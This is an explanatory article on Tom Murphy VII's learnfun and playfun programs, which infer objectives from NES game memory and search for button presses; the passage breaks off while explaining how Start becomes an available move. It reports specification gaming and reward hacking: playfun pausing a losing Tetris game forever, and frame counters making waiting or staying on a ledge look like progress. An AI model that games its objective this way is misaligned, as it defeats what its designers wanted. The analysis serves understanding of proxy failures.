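# Pausing Tetris forever and other failures of objectives read from game memory

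## What did Murphy build, and what does a game's memory contain?

In 2013 a computer program played the Nintendo version of Tetris and stacked the pieces so badly that it never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused it and never unpaused.

Tom Murphy VII wrote the program, playfun, and a companion program, learnfun, to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s home console. According to *Learnfun and Playfun*, the abstract of Murphy's talk at the Strange Loop programming conference, learnfun deduces from a person's play what "winning" is, and playfun looks for the button presses that "win" the most. Neither program contains the rules of any game. On Super Mario Bros., playfun did well and finished the first level every time. Murphy then ran it on Tetris with the same settings.

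Why the program paused a losing game forever depends on the information it had, which was only the contents of 2,048 bytes of memory and a short recording of a person playing.

### A real result at a joke conference

Murphy did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, on a branch of programming-language theory unconnected to games. His biography for the Strange Loop talk calls him a "whimsical research-hobbyist". *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes both programs and reports how they did on seven games. It appeared on 1 April 2013 at SIGBOVIK, an annual Carnegie Mellon conference that publishes mostly jokes. The 2013 meeting invited work on subjects including "Artificial Stupidity" and patent trolling. *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013* (Association for Computational Heresy, 2013) includes Murphy's paper alongside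 a Marxist programme for version control and two separate articles on apparatus for pressing the space bar.

A year later the organisers lightheartedly sorted their past papers by whether the idea and the treatment were serious. SIGBOVIK (2014) counted 15 of the 25 pieces from 2013 as humorous treatments of humorous ideas and six as serious treatments of humorous ideas. Papers of the second kind often come with something that works, such as a website or a piece of software, and Murphy's fits that description. He seems to have expected doubts, because his introduction includes a disclaimer for the SIGBOVIK audience: "This work is 100% real." Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* repeated the assurance and added that its reporter had found nobody calling the work a prank.

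The reviews in the proceedings are jokes too, so publication there doesn't show that a referee checked anything. But Murphy released his source code and videos of the games, and GitHub hosts a later copy of the code that somebody adapted for Linux. He also wrote up every game he tried, including the bad ones. His account of what playfun did in those games is therefore fairly reliable. His explanations of why it did those things are less certain, since he mostly worked them out from graphs and from watching the play, and he hedges many of them with "probably".

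### What the console keeps in memory

The NES is a very small computer, with an eight-bit processor running at 1.79 megahertz and 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory. A byte is eight binary digits and can hold any whole number from 0 to 255. This general-purpose memory is the game memory, where a game keeps its working numbers. Murphy prints all of it at one moment as a picture 64 dots wide and 32 high. The console also has memory for graphics, and some cartridges can add more memory, but his programs use neither.

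The controller has eight buttons: up, down, left, right, select, start, B and A. The console puts out about 60 pictures a second (60.0988), and a game can read the controller only once per picture. Each such step is called a frame. Since each button is either down or up, there are 256 possible inputs on any frame, and a single byte records which one the player chose. The button presses for an hour of play therefore take up about 216,000 bytes.

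With so little room, programmers usually gave each important fact a permanent place in memory. A location's number is its address, which programmers write in base 16 with the prefix "0x". Murphy's examples come from Super Mario Bros., where he puts the number of lives at 0x757, the current world at 0x75F and the current level within that world at 0x760. His address for the lives appears to be wrong. Data Crystal's *Super Mario Bros./RAM map*, a list on a hobbyists' wiki, gives the same addresses for the world and the level but 0x75A for the lives. *SuperMarioBros Disassembly*, doppelganger and McFadden's labelled listing of the game's code, has a flag related to the game's clock at 0x757. The error doesn't affect the method, because learnfun gets no information about what any address means.

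A handful of entries from Data Crystal's map give an idea of what the memory holds:

| Address | Contents | What a rise usually means |
|---|---|---|
| 0x0009 | Frame counter | Time has passed |
| 0x006D | Mario's horizontal position in the level | He has moved to the right |
| 0x0754 | Mario's size | Something has hit him |
| 0x075A | Lives | He has earned an extra life |
| 0x075F | World | He has reached the next world |
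| 0x0760 | Level within the world | He has reached the next level |
| 0x07DD to 0x07E2 | Score, one decimal digit to a byte | He has scored points |
| 0x07F8 to 0x07FA | Digits of the countdown clock | The clock has started afresh |

Several of these numbers do track success. But according to Data Crystal, the number for Mario's size goes down when he eats a mushroom, which makes him bigger and is good for him, and up when he gets hurt. The frame counter is unrelated to success because it is free-running, meaning that it rises with time whatever the player does. The rest of the memory includes the positions of enemies, the state of the music and several dozen timers, and nothing in the bytes marks the score as more important than the timing of an animation.

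### Emulators, and going back in time

Both programs run the games on an emulator, a program that imitates the console exactly. The emulator stores the game memory in a 2,048-byte array, carries out the processor's instructions one after another on a copy of the cartridge's contents, and can take button presses from a file, another program or a person. Murphy used FCEUX, an emulator popular for its accuracy and its tools for recording play.

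Emulation is deterministic, so the same inputs from the same starting state always produce the same game. Murphy mentions one exception on real hardware: when the machine is switched on, its memory holds whatever happened to be there. Emulators fill the memory with a fixed pattern instead, so even the first frames repeat exactly. Things that look like luck to a player are also deterministic. The order of the pieces in Tetris depends only on the state of the machine and the inputs so far, so a program that replays those inputs will get the same pieces.

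This is why a recording of a game needs to contain only the button presses. Anyone with the same game and a compatible emulator can play them back and recover the memory at every frame. Because playfun outputs such a recording, others can inspect its results in the same way.

The emulator can also save its complete state, which includes the game memory and everything else it needs to resume, such as the contents of the processor's registers. Murphy stripped FCEUX down so that another program could control it with a few simple operations: supply one input and advance one frame, read the 2,048 bytes of memory, save the state, and restore a saved state. With these, a program can press a button, see how the memory changed, then go back to the moment before and press a different button. Murphy calls this time travel. His computer took about 500 microseconds to emulate one frame, or about 2,000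 frames a second, which is more than 30 times the speed of the console.

A human player who misjudges a jump on a real console loses a life, but playfun can misjudge the same jump many times and leave no trace of it in the finished recording.

### From a recording to something to aim for

Learnfun starts from a demonstration, a recording of someone doing a task from which a program infers what to aim for. Murphy's demonstrations were short, and the one for Super Mario Bros. ran to about 4,000 frames, a little over a minute. Learnfun reads the game's memory at each frame and finds bytes, and combinations of bytes, that tended to rise as the person played. From these it builds a set of objectives, which are quantities or orderings that a program tries to increase, and weights each one by how well it fits the recording. It also cuts the recorded button presses into short pieces for playfun to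 reuse.

Playfun then takes the game, the weighted objectives and the pieces of recorded input. It tries many continuations on the emulator to build up a sequence of button presses that raises the objectives.

Murphy's method depends on the assumption that "winning always consists of a value going up", which he says is a simplification. In Mario, for example, the player's position in the level, the score and the world number all increase. The programs look for these changes only in the game's memory and ignore the picture and sound. Murphy designed them this way because he wanted a method that was "amusingly elegant" and not "customized to the game", so that its successes would show how much of a game such a crude idea could capture.

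The programs can ignore the picture without losing much information, because a game works out what to draw from numbers in its memory, and most of what a player sees is stored there in some form. However, the programs are not told what the numbers represent. A person who sees a gap in a row on a Tetris screen knows that it is a problem, but the programs receive the gap only as a few bytes among 2,048.

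The part about values going up is more fragile. Some values that matter go down when the player does well, like the byte for Mario's size, or an opponent's health in a fighting game, which Murphy cites as a case the method cannot handle. Other values rise without mattering. A frame counter rises throughout a good demonstration, just as the score does, and the assumption alone gives no basis for ranking the score above it. Murphy knew that his objectives included counters of this kind, which are relevant to the Tetris pause.

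AI researchers call objectives like learnfun's proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of what someone really wants. Murphy wanted programs that play games well, but no byte in memory measures that, so he used bytes that went up while he was playing. Proxies are common and often harmless, and in Super Mario Bros. moving to the right is a very good one. A proxy fails when a program finds a way to raise it without getting any closer to what the person wanted.

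Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for cases where a system satisfies its stated objective in a way that defeats its designer's purpose. The Tetris pause looks like a clear case, since a paused game cannot be lost and nobody would call it playing Tetris. It is slightly unusual because the designer usually writes the objective that the system exploits, whereas Murphy wrote a general procedure for extracting objectives from recordings. The flaw, wherever exactly it lies, came from that procedure.

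### Search, not reinforcement learning

Playfun does not use reinforcement learning, the method behind many game-playing programs in the news. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward based on the outcome, and gradually adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. After training, the policy can play by itself, including in situations that never came up during training.

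Playfun chooses its button presses by search and never learns a policy of that sort. It runs the game forward on the emulator from the current state, compares the resulting memories, then goes back and commits to the inputs that came out best. It does adjust how often it tries particular short input sequences during a run, but without the emulator's ability to restore a saved state, it could not choose its next move. At the end of a run it has one fixed sequence of button presses for one game. If the starting position changes slightly, that sequence may well make Mario fall into a pit.

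Most of the learning happens in learnfun, which derives objectives from a recording of a person who already knows how to play. Vice therefore exaggerated a little when its headline described the program as teaching itself. Murphy did propose, as future work, a version that would teach itself. It would start with no recording and no objectives, press buttons at random, find which bytes it could increase, and work from those.

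## How does learnfun turn a recording into objectives?

Super Mario Bros. keeps the world number in one byte and the level number in another, and neither byte measures progress by itself. As a player advances from World 1-1 to World 1-4 and then to World 2-1, the level byte goes 1, 2, 3, 4 and then drops back to 1, so an objective that rewarded a higher level number would penalize reaching World 2. The world number never drops, but it stays the same for four levels at a time, so an objective based on it would give no credit for getting from 1-1 to 1-2.

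Together, the world and level numbers track progress through the game. Of two moments, the one in the higher world is further along, and the levels matter only if the worlds are equal. Murphy writes this as the pair ⟨world, level⟩. It is a lexicographic ordering, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first.

The general definition uses a list of addresses, L = ⟨L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ⟩, and compares two memories, A and B:

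- A and B are tied under L if they hold the same byte at every address on the list.
- Otherwise, find the first address on the list where they differ. Whichever memory has the smaller byte there ranks lower.

Addresses after that first difference have no effect, however much their contents changed. This is why the start of World 2 outranks the end of World 1 under ⟨world, level⟩.

The same method also handles numbers too large for one byte. When a two-byte count goes from 255 to 256, its low byte falls from 255 to 0 and its high byte rises from 0 to 1, so the change counts as a rise under the ordering ⟨high byte, low byte⟩. Programmers differ over which byte to store first, but the list can name addresses in any order. It can also combine unrelated bytes. In one of Murphy's examples, ⟨world, lives, low byte of score⟩, an extra life outranks any number of points.

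### Valid, tight and maximal

Learnfun builds lists of addresses that fit the recording rather than trying every possible list, since 2,048 addresses allow more than four million lists of just two entries. Murphy defines a good fit by three conditions.

A list is valid if no memory in the recording ranks below the one just before it. This condition is weak because it allows ties. Even an empty list is valid, since it ranks all memories equally. Any list made by cutting entries off the end of a valid list is also valid.

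To get something more useful than the empty list, Murphy asks for lists that are maximal, meaning that no further address can be added to the end without making the list invalid. But a byte that never changes during the recording can go anywhere in a list without affecting any comparison, so a maximal list would have to include every such byte. Learnfun would then produce enormous numbers of long, equivalent lists.

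The remaining condition, tightness, excludes the idle bytes. A list is tight if, for every address in it, the recording contains two consecutive memories that match at all the earlier addresses and the byte at this address rises from the first memory to the second. Murphy's printed formula has two indices swapped, but his explanation and pseudocode agree on this meaning. A maximal tight valid ordering is a list to which no address can be added at the end while keeping it both valid and tight.

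### Building a list one byte at a time

The algorithm follows almost directly from the definitions:

1. Start with an empty list, so that every pair of neighbouring memories is tied.
2. Among the addresses not yet on the list, find those whose byte never falls within any tied pair.
3. Of these, keep the ones whose byte rises within at least one tied pair.
4. If none are left, stop. Otherwise pick one at random, put it on the end of the list, and return to step 2 with whatever pairs are still tied.

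A later byte can fall between two memories if an earlier byte has already separated them, so the level number can drop from 4 to 1 without breaking the ordering. The algorithm needs to check only neighbouring memories, because if no memory ranks below its predecessor, none can rank below anything earlier. Each new entry in a list separates at least one tied pair, so the list cannot have more entries than the recording has neighbouring pairs, and the algorithm must finish.

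Later entries on the list rest on less evidence. The first byte must never fall during the recording. By the end of the list there may be only one tied pair left, and any byte that happened to rise there will qualify.

Here is a game with three bytes of memory and a recording of four frames:

| Frame | Level | Position in the level | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
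| 3 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 13 |

There are three pairs of neighbouring frames, and all three are tied while the list is empty. The level and the counter both qualify, since the level never falls and rises once, and the counter rises in every pair. The position falls from 3 to 1 between frames 3 and 4, which rules it out for now.

Suppose the algorithm picks the level. That separates frames 3 and 4 but leaves frames 1 and 2 tied, and frames 2 and 3 tied. The position rises in both tied pairs, so it now qualifies, and picking it gives ⟨level, position⟩, the objective a person would want. But the counter also rises in both, so the algorithm could just as well produce ⟨level, counter⟩.

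Suppose instead that the algorithm picks the counter first. The counter separates all three pairs, so the algorithm stops with ⟨counter⟩. This list meets all three conditions but shows only how long the game has been running. If every choice is equally likely, the algorithm produces ⟨counter⟩ half the time and each of the other two lists a quarter of the time, so only one run in four gives an ordering without the counter.

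### What a real ordering contained

Murphy printed one of the orderings that learnfun produced from his whole demonstration of Super Mario Bros., a list of 43 memory addresses. He did not identify them, but some can be looked up in Data Crystal's map of the game's memory. The number of lives is in 32nd place and the level number in 33rd. None of the score's six digits is on the list. The world number is also missing, which makes sense because the demonstration only got as far as World 1-2.

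The absence of the score is more surprising. Murphy supposed that the score might be part of every ordering, because it never goes down, but he said he had deliberately never checked, to avoid being tempted to adapt the method to particular games. He also suggested why it might be absent. The score's bytes may hold something other than zero while the game is starting up, so they would fall when the game cleared them, and one fall in a tied pair is enough to exclude a byte.

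Murphy was not impressed with this ordering. Over long stretches of the recording, it ranks each memory equal to the next, so it can't guide play there. It rises smoothly in places, but these are the transitions between levels, when the game ignores the controller. He thought the bytes responsible were probably timers.

### Clocks that pass for progress

The counter in the worked example fits because it never returns to zero, as a real one-byte counter eventually does. Data Crystal's *Contra (NES)/RAM map* lists a frame counter for the shooting game Contra that counts from 0 to 255 and then starts again. Such a counter wraps every 256 frames, or about every 4 seconds, and falls by 255 each time. It therefore cannot be the first entry in an ordering for any stretch of play that includes a wrap.

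A two-byte counter does not have this problem. Its high byte rises once every 256 frames and does not fall until the whole counter overflows, so it qualifies at the start. Its low byte does not qualify at first because it keeps wrapping, but it wraps only when the high byte rises. Once the high byte is on the list, those pairs of frames are no longer tied, so the low byte qualifies too, and ⟨high byte, low byte⟩ rises on every frame. If the counter starts from zero, this ordering stays valid for 65,536 frames, or about 18 minutes, much longer than the Mario demonstration, which lasted a little over one minute.

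Learnfun accepts the counter for the same reason it accepts ⟨world, level⟩. In both pairs, one byte rises each time the other drops back. The two pairs behave alike in the recording, so the algorithm can't accept the world and level while rejecting the counter.

One-byte counters can also get in, though less easily. A counter can join the list as a tie-breaker if other bytes have already separated the pairs in which it wraps. The frame counter in Super Mario Bros. seems to be one byte, since Data Crystal lists a different value at the next address. It is not among the 43 addresses that Murphy printed.

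Murphy notes in his paper that merely waiting usually improves some objectives, because of frame counters and the music cursor, which tracks how far the game has got through a tune. In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, a discussion among people who make computer-assisted recordings of games, Patashu responded by suggesting gradually reducing the weight of anything that rises regardless. Patashu added that some of these numbers might stop rising while the player's character is dying, in which case they would carry useful information.

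### Why one ordering is not enough

Learnfun picks at random, so a single run may well produce a useless objective. Murphy's example is the high byte of the score, which might rise only once in the whole recording. Running the algorithm many times compensates for unlucky picks.

Validity is too strict, a more basic problem that repetition doesn't solve. Mario's position is an excellent measure of progress within a level, but if the player steps back once to get round an obstacle, the position falls and learnfun rejects it. The start of a recording is especially troublesome because a game usually spends the first few hundred frames setting up its memory, and the bytes pass through values unrelated to play. *Learnfun & Playfun* (Tom 7, 2013), the instructions that Murphy distributed with his code, explains that learnfun skips everything before the first button press. But in many games the first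 press only gets the player past the title screen, and more setup follows.

Murphy therefore runs the algorithm on slices, which are selections of frames from the recording:

| Slice | Orderings learned | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The whole recording after the first press | 50 | Values that really never fall |
| Each tenth of the recording | 3 per tenth | Rules that the player seldom breaks, and sections with unusual aims |
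| Every 100th frame | 10, with different starting frames | Slow growth, ignoring brief reversals |
| Every 250th frame | The same scheme | The same, over longer gaps |
| Every 1,000th frame | 1 for each of 10 starting frames | The same, over still longer gaps |

This comes to at least 110 orderings. The widely spaced samples help because they skip most frames. Taking every 100th frame gives one snapshot of memory every 1.7 seconds, so if Mario steps back for half a second between two samples, his position still appears to rise throughout.

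Murphy wrote that the orderings from tenths of the recording "look pretty random", and he would not vouch for them. On his graph of ten such orderings for Mario, most rise most of the time, but many fall back to zero at around frame 3,100, where World 1-2 begins. Judging by eye, he preferred the orderings from every 100th frame, which climb well over the whole recording but jump about from one frame to the next. He also chose the slice sizes by looking at graphs, and did not adjust them once he had started to watch the program play.

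Sampling fewer frames leaves less evidence. Taking every 1,000th frame of the Mario demonstration leaves about four memories. Four unrelated numbers come out in ascending order one time in 24, so among a few hundred bytes that change unpredictably, several will look like steady progress by chance. Taking every 100th frame leaves 40 memories, which makes such a coincidence practically impossible for the first entry on a list, though not for the last few.

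Slicing does not exclude clocks, because an ordering that never falls over the whole recording never falls over a selection of its frames either. A two-byte counter therefore qualifies in every slice. Short slices also allow one-byte counters. Murphy's demonstration for The Karate Kid was 1,644 frames long, so each tenth was about 164 frames. A counter that wraps every 256 frames can wrap at most seven times in the whole recording and at most once in any tenth. At least three of the tenths would therefore have no wrap, and a one-byte frame counter would be a complete ordering by itself in those tenths.

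### Value fraction and weight

The slices produce a mixed collection of orderings, and learnfun weights each one by how well it fits the whole recording, including the frames not used to learn it. This is difficult because one ordering may compare two bytes and another 43, so their raw values have no common unit.

Murphy's solution is the value fraction. For an ordering L, learnfun collects the values at L's addresses in every memory of the recording, sorts them lexicographically and removes duplicates. Call the resulting list V, and number its entries from 0. To find the value fraction of a memory M, take the first entry in V that is at least as high as M's own values. If that is entry number i, then

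VF(M) = i / |V|,

where |V| is the number of entries. The lowest memory in the recording gets 0 and the highest gets slightly less than 1. If playfun later reaches a memory that ranks above everything in the recording, the program returns 1.

This scale records only the rank of a value, not its size. If the recording contains no scores in between, a jump of 10,000 points moves the score up one place, just as a rise of 10 does. The scale also doesn't reflect how long a value lasted. Murphy noticed that the sequence 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 10, 11 gives the same list V as 0, 1, 10, 11, and doubted that this was desirable.

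The weight of an ordering is the value fraction of the last memory minus that of the first:

weight(L) = VF(M_last) − VF(M_first).

If the result is negative, learnfun sets it to 0, which switches the ordering off. Murphy originally thought of the weight as the sum of the changes in value fraction from each frame to the next. That sum adds and subtracts every intermediate value once, so only the first and last values remain. An ordering can therefore fall for most of the recording and still get a high weight if it recovers by the end.

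In the worked example, ⟨level, position⟩ takes the values (1,1), (1,2), (1,3) and (2,1). They are all different and already in order, so the value fractions are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the weight is 3/4. The counter takes the values 10, 11, 12 and 13, so it has the same value fractions and weight, as does ⟨level, counter⟩. By this measure, getting through the level and letting time pass describe what the player was doing equally well.

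The measure favours a clock more as recordings get longer. A clock fits Murphy's description of the ideal objective, which is lowest on the first frame, highest on the last, and rises steadily in between. A recording of n frames can contain at most n different values, so no weight can exceed 1 − 1/n, and a counter that rises on every frame without wrapping reaches that limit. Over 4,000 frames its weight would be 0.99975. The high byte of a score that rose once would get 1/2. When World 1-2 started, an ordering that began with Mario's position in the level would lose most of its gains, with only about 900 frames left to recover them.

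### Fifty orderings with the same curve

While drawing a figure for his paper, Murphy plotted the value fraction of orderings learned from the whole Mario recording. They all seemed to follow the same curve, even though the random choices had led to different addresses. He could not explain this, and said it was surprising and needed investigation.

Any two finished lists from the same slice have the same curve over that slice. A valid ordering never falls over the recording it came from, so its curve depends only on which neighbouring memories it separates and which it leaves tied. Suppose A and B are finished lists from the same slice, and B separates some pair that A leaves tied. The first byte in B that separates any such pair cannot fall in any pair that A leaves tied, because all those pairs are still tied in B just before it, and a fall would make B invalid. The byte also rises in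 at least one of them. It therefore meets both tests for joining the end of A, which means A was not finished. So A and B must separate exactly the same pairs.

The 50 orderings from the whole recording therefore all get the same weight, whatever bytes they contain. Any formula that used only these curves would also weight them equally. Murphy suggested measuring how far each ordering departs from a steady rise, but that measure would be the same for all 50. The orderings still differ in how they rank memories that are not in the recording, which playfun produces all the time, but the recording gives no reason to trust one ordering over another.

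The argument also shows how hard it is to avoid a clock by luck. Suppose a game has a two-byte frame counter that does not overflow during the demonstration. The counter by itself is a finished list that separates every pair of neighbouring memories, so every other finished list from the whole recording must separate them too. In some frames nothing changes except timers and counters, so only a timer or counter can separate those memories. Each of the 50 orderings must therefore include at least one, if only as a tie-breaker when nothing more important has changed.

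Super Mario Bros. partly avoids this problem. The long flat stretches in its curve show that no combination of bytes rose on every frame of the recording. In the Tetris graph, Murphy thought he could see frame counters rising smoothly throughout.

### A mistake in the sum

For most of the project the weights were wrong. Murphy's code calculated each weight as a sum of changes in value fraction, as in his original idea, but it began one step too early, with a change from a nonexistent memory before the first one. The code treated that memory's value fraction as 0, so the sum counted the whole of the first value fraction as an improvement. The other terms cancelled, leaving only the value fraction of the last memory.

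An ordering's starting value therefore had no effect on its weight. An ordering that rose from 0 to 0.6 over the recording got a weight of 0.6, but so did one that fell from 0.9 to 0.6, which should have got 0. Orderings that fell all the way to the bottom still got 0, because their last value fraction was 0. But when an ordering fell only part of the way, playfun searched for button presses that raised it, even though it had gone down while a person was playing well.

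Murphy found the mistake on an aeroplane, when he was explaining the formula in his paper and noticed that the code looked "kind of fishy". He replaced the sum with the difference between the last value fraction and the first. Mario then finished World 1-2, where he had previously got stuck on a ledge, and Murphy called this "a huge breakthrough". He had spent about six weekends on that one spot, mostly adjusting how playfun searches, without checking whether it was searching for the right things. He came to believe that a simpler search might be enough, and that he needed to work on how orderings are generated and weighted. After thousands of hours of computing with the old weights, he had tried the corrected program on that level only about three times, but it succeeded each time.

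The correction did not affect the 50 orderings from the whole recording. A valid ordering has its lowest value on the first frame, so its first value fraction is 0 and the faulty sum gave the right answer. A frame counter that did not wrap during the demonstration had the same nearly perfect weight before and after the fix.

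## How does playfun choose which buttons to press?

To choose between button presses, playfun scores how much better one moment in a game is than another. In the simplest version Murphy describes, the program compares the game's memory before and after some inputs and adds up the full weights of the objectives that rose, regardless of how much each one rose.

In Murphy's first attempt to use this kind of score, the program saved the emulator's state on every frame, tried each of the 256 possible inputs for one frame, and chose the one with the best score. At best, Mario twitched in place. A single input rarely affects a player's progress by the next frame, so the scores gave the program little basis for choosing.

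Trying every longer sequence is impossible, because each extra frame multiplies the number of sequences by 256. Ten frames, a sixth of a second of play, allow about 1.2 × 10²⁴ sequences. Most of these sequences are also useless. Players almost never press left and right together, they hold the jump button for 10 to 20 frames at a time, and they use some combinations, such as right with B for running, much more than others.

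### Borrowing the player's habits

Murphy took sensible button presses from the recording rather than writing rules for them. Learnfun cuts the player's inputs into consecutive runs of 10 frames, called motifs, and weights each motif by how often it occurs. The Mario demonstration gives about 400 runs, many of them variations on holding right, with or without the jump button. Ten frames is roughly how quickly a person can change buttons, though Murphy admits he more or less made the number up. Adding motifs was one of the biggest immediate improvements he made to the program.

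The program now tried every motif from the current state and committed to the one that scored best. Mario got moving, but he did little better than he would have with randomly chosen motifs. He avoided enemies only by luck. He also had trouble with pipes, because jumping high enough requires holding the button for 40 or 50 frames. That takes four or five suitable motifs in a row, and the program chose each one without considering the next.

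### Looking past the next move

Scoring a move by the memory immediately after it also gives the program no warning of danger. When Mario runs at a Goomba, a small walking enemy, he reaches a point where he can no longer stop or jump in time, but he doesn't die until several frames later. The same is true when his jump is too short to cross a pit. Murphy explains that even death doesn't change the game's memory much until the screen between lives appears and the game returns Mario to a checkpoint.

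Murphy's remedy was to judge a motif by what could follow it, much as chess programs judge a capture by the position it leads to. After trying a motif, the program played several random continuations from the resulting state, each made of 300 to 500 frames of random motifs, and scored them. At first, Murphy scored the motif by its worst continuation. Mario then jumped cleanly over Goombas but dithered in front of medium-sized pits. A program that considers only the worst outcome can also do quite well by leaving Mario at the start of the level until time runs out. Murphy therefore generated a second batch of random continuations and added the score of the best one.

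That version worked fairly well, but Murphy came to think it was wrong about both the worst and the best continuations. The worst shouldn't count, because playfun chooses its own inputs and never has to follow it. The best should count only if the program can find it again, and this version discarded its continuations after every decision. It could send Mario towards a platform because one lucky trial had landed there, then fail to rediscover the inputs for landing.

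Since the emulator is deterministic, a sequence that worked once will work again from the same state. The final version therefore keeps its continuations, which Murphy calls futures, from one decision to the next.

### One round of the final loop

Playfun maintains 40 futures, which it builds by stringing random motifs together, with heavier motifs more likely to appear. Each future has its own target length between 50 and 800 frames. A round of the loop goes like this:

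1. Save the current state of the game.
2. Cut the first 10 frames off each future. These are the candidate moves. If some are identical, keep one copy and make the number up to 40 with random motifs.
3. From the saved state, play one candidate move and then what remains of one future. Compare the memory at the end with the memory at the start of the round.
4. Do this for every pairing of a move with a future, which makes 1,600 trials.
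5. Commit to the move with the best score by adding its 10 frames to the finished recording.
6. Adjust the weights of the motifs, replace the worst futures, and add random motifs to any future that is now shorter than its target length.

Playfun tries each move followed by the rest of its own future and by the rest of each of the other 39, so it can combine the start of a jump from one future with a landing from another. The future that made the winning move look good remains in the collection, and its next 10 frames become a candidate in the next round. Murphy considers this the key to the design because it lets playfun carry out a good plan once it has found one. He says the loop guarantees this, which is slightly too strong, because step 6 could discard a future that ended well after the winning move but badly after most of the others.

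### Scoring moves and scoring futures

Each trial gives a positive result if the objectives rose on balance and a negative one if they fell. When playfun scores a move, it counts only the positive results, so the score is never negative. When it scores a future, it adds up that future's results after each of the 40 moves, including the negative ones.

Murphy doesn't give a formula for the move's score, but his description fits a sum of the positive results. Here is an example with made-up numbers, in which Mario is at the edge of a pit and playfun has only three moves and three futures:

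| Move | Then jump to the right | Then walk left | Then press nothing | Move's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 6 | −5 | −5 | 6 |
| Stand still | 3 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Step back | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| **Future's score** | 11 | −8 | −5 | |

After the jump, two of the three futures drop Mario into the pit. If playfun counted losses, the jump would total −4 and standing still would total 3, so Mario would stay where he was. Because playfun counts only gains, the jump scores highest. This is sensible because playfun can follow the jump with the one future that gets him across.

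The drawback is that a move scores 0 if every future after it ends in a loss, whether the losses are slight or catastrophic. A move that leads to even a small gain in one future will score higher.

Playfun scores futures differently because it has to decide which ones to keep. In the example, walking left does badly whatever Mario does first, so playfun would drop it first. The real program drops the five worst futures in each round and replaces seven other poor ones with mutated copies of the best. A mutation keeps the first half of the best future and builds a new second half from random motifs. Having several copies makes playfun less likely to ruin a good future by adding a bad ending.

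One time in seven, a mutation also swaps left with right, up with down, A with B, and Start with Select throughout the sequence. Murphy hoped this would help when Mario was stuck and needed to turn round.

### An hour of computing for 16 seconds of play

All these trials make playfun very slow. According to Murphy, playfun took about an hour to produce 1,000 frames, or 16 seconds of play, on a high-end desktop computer.

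His other figures roughly agree with this. If futures average 425 frames, halfway between the shortest and the longest, the 1,600 trials in a round require emulating about 680,000 frames. At 500 microseconds per frame, choosing a sixth of a second of play takes 340 seconds of computing. Murphy divided the work among up to 12 copies of the program running at once, which would reduce the time to about 28 seconds for a round and about 47 minutes for 1,000 frames of play. Playfun also stores the results of recent steps so it doesn't have to emulate the same input from the same state twice.

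Murphy found that using more futures always seemed to improve the play, but doubling their number roughly quadruples the work, because each future supplies both a candidate move and a continuation. Murphy, writing as Tom 7, later said he often ran playfun for many days to get a few minutes of play. That is slower than the rate in his paper, which works out to nearly seven minutes of play a day.

### Why futures run to 800 frames

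The longest futures cover about 13 seconds of play, so nothing later affects playfun's choice. Murphy thought this limit had to be longer than the time between Mario's death and his reappearance. The objectives hardly fall until the game puts Mario back at a checkpoint, so a future that stops before then can look as good as one in which he survives.

If the game takes D frames to bring Mario back after he dies, an 800-frame future will show a death only if it happens in the first 800 − D frames, and a future shorter than D frames will show none. Murphy disliked setting this limit because the right value depends on the game. He thought a recording of the player dying could provide it, but that would complicate learnfun's output.

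Even when a death occurs in a future that playfun tests, playfun counts it only as a fall in the objectives. Soon after Mario finished World 1-2 for the first time, he jumped into the first pit in World 1-3. Murphy suspected that this was the best future available, because going back one screen was a small setback, the number of lives wasn't among the objectives, and the other futures were probably making no progress. The number of lives does appear in the ordering he printed, but too far down the list to decide many comparisons.

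Patashu thought the program could finish simple platform games if it looked a bit further ahead and were somehow more averse to death. But longer futures would take more computing and would not necessarily give better predictions. Playfun fills the far end of each future with random motifs, so the last few seconds often show what would happen if Mario played badly.

### Going back to replace old moves

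The main loop never takes back a move, which was a problem in World 1-2. A ledge there holds four coins, which raise the score, so Mario jumped up to collect them. He had to turn round to get out, but kept jumping against the wall until time ran out. A bug in the game let the screen scroll slightly as he did this. According to Murphy, these small scrolls, together with the frame counter and the position in the music, made staying on the ledge look good enough that Mario never left.

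Murphy added backtracking to deal with this. At intervals, playfun returns to a saved state, typically several hundred frames back, and looks for a better way to play everything since then. It tries random inputs and altered versions of the original sequence, made by swapping opposite buttons, reversing stretches, blanking out button presses or removing stretches. It tests the most promising replacements against its current futures and keeps the original unless a replacement scores better.

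Backtracking did not get Mario off the ledge. He left only after Murphy corrected the error in how learnfun weighted the objectives. Murphy wrote that the only risk in backtracking, apart from the time it takes, was that the objectives might be bad. For example, if an objective includes a frame counter, removing a pointless delay gives the counter less time to rise, so the objective ranks the shorter sequence below an otherwise equivalent longer one.

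### When every future was waiting

Playfun adjusts the weights of the motifs as it plays, because what suits a program may differ from what suited the person in the recording. People, for instance, tend to hesitate before obstacles more than a program needs to. If the move it has just chosen matches a motif, playfun raises that motif's weight when the game seems to be progressing and lowers it when the game seems to be going backwards. It measures progress with value fractions, calculated from a sample of the memories it has seen during its own play, rather than by checking whether any objective rose, since some move nearly always raises one.

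During development, Murphy sometimes saw the weight of one motif, "press no buttons", grow out of control until all the futures consisted of waiting. Counters that run on their own keep rising during a wait, so playfun could count waiting as progress. Each time it did, it gave the motif more weight, so the futures it built afterwards contained more waiting, and so did its candidate moves. Murphy also blamed the replacement of bad futures, which removed the alternatives to waiting.

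He added two safeguards. Each motif's weight has a maximum and a minimum, and five of the 40 futures are built without the weights, so rare motifs are as likely to appear in them as common ones. This means playfun always has something to try besides waiting, but it still scores the results the same way, so waiting gets credit for every counter that rises.

### How Start becomes an available move

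Apart from occasionally swapping opposite buttons, playfun presses only what the player pressed in the recording. The player often has to press Start to get through the title screen and menus, and in most games Start also pauses play.

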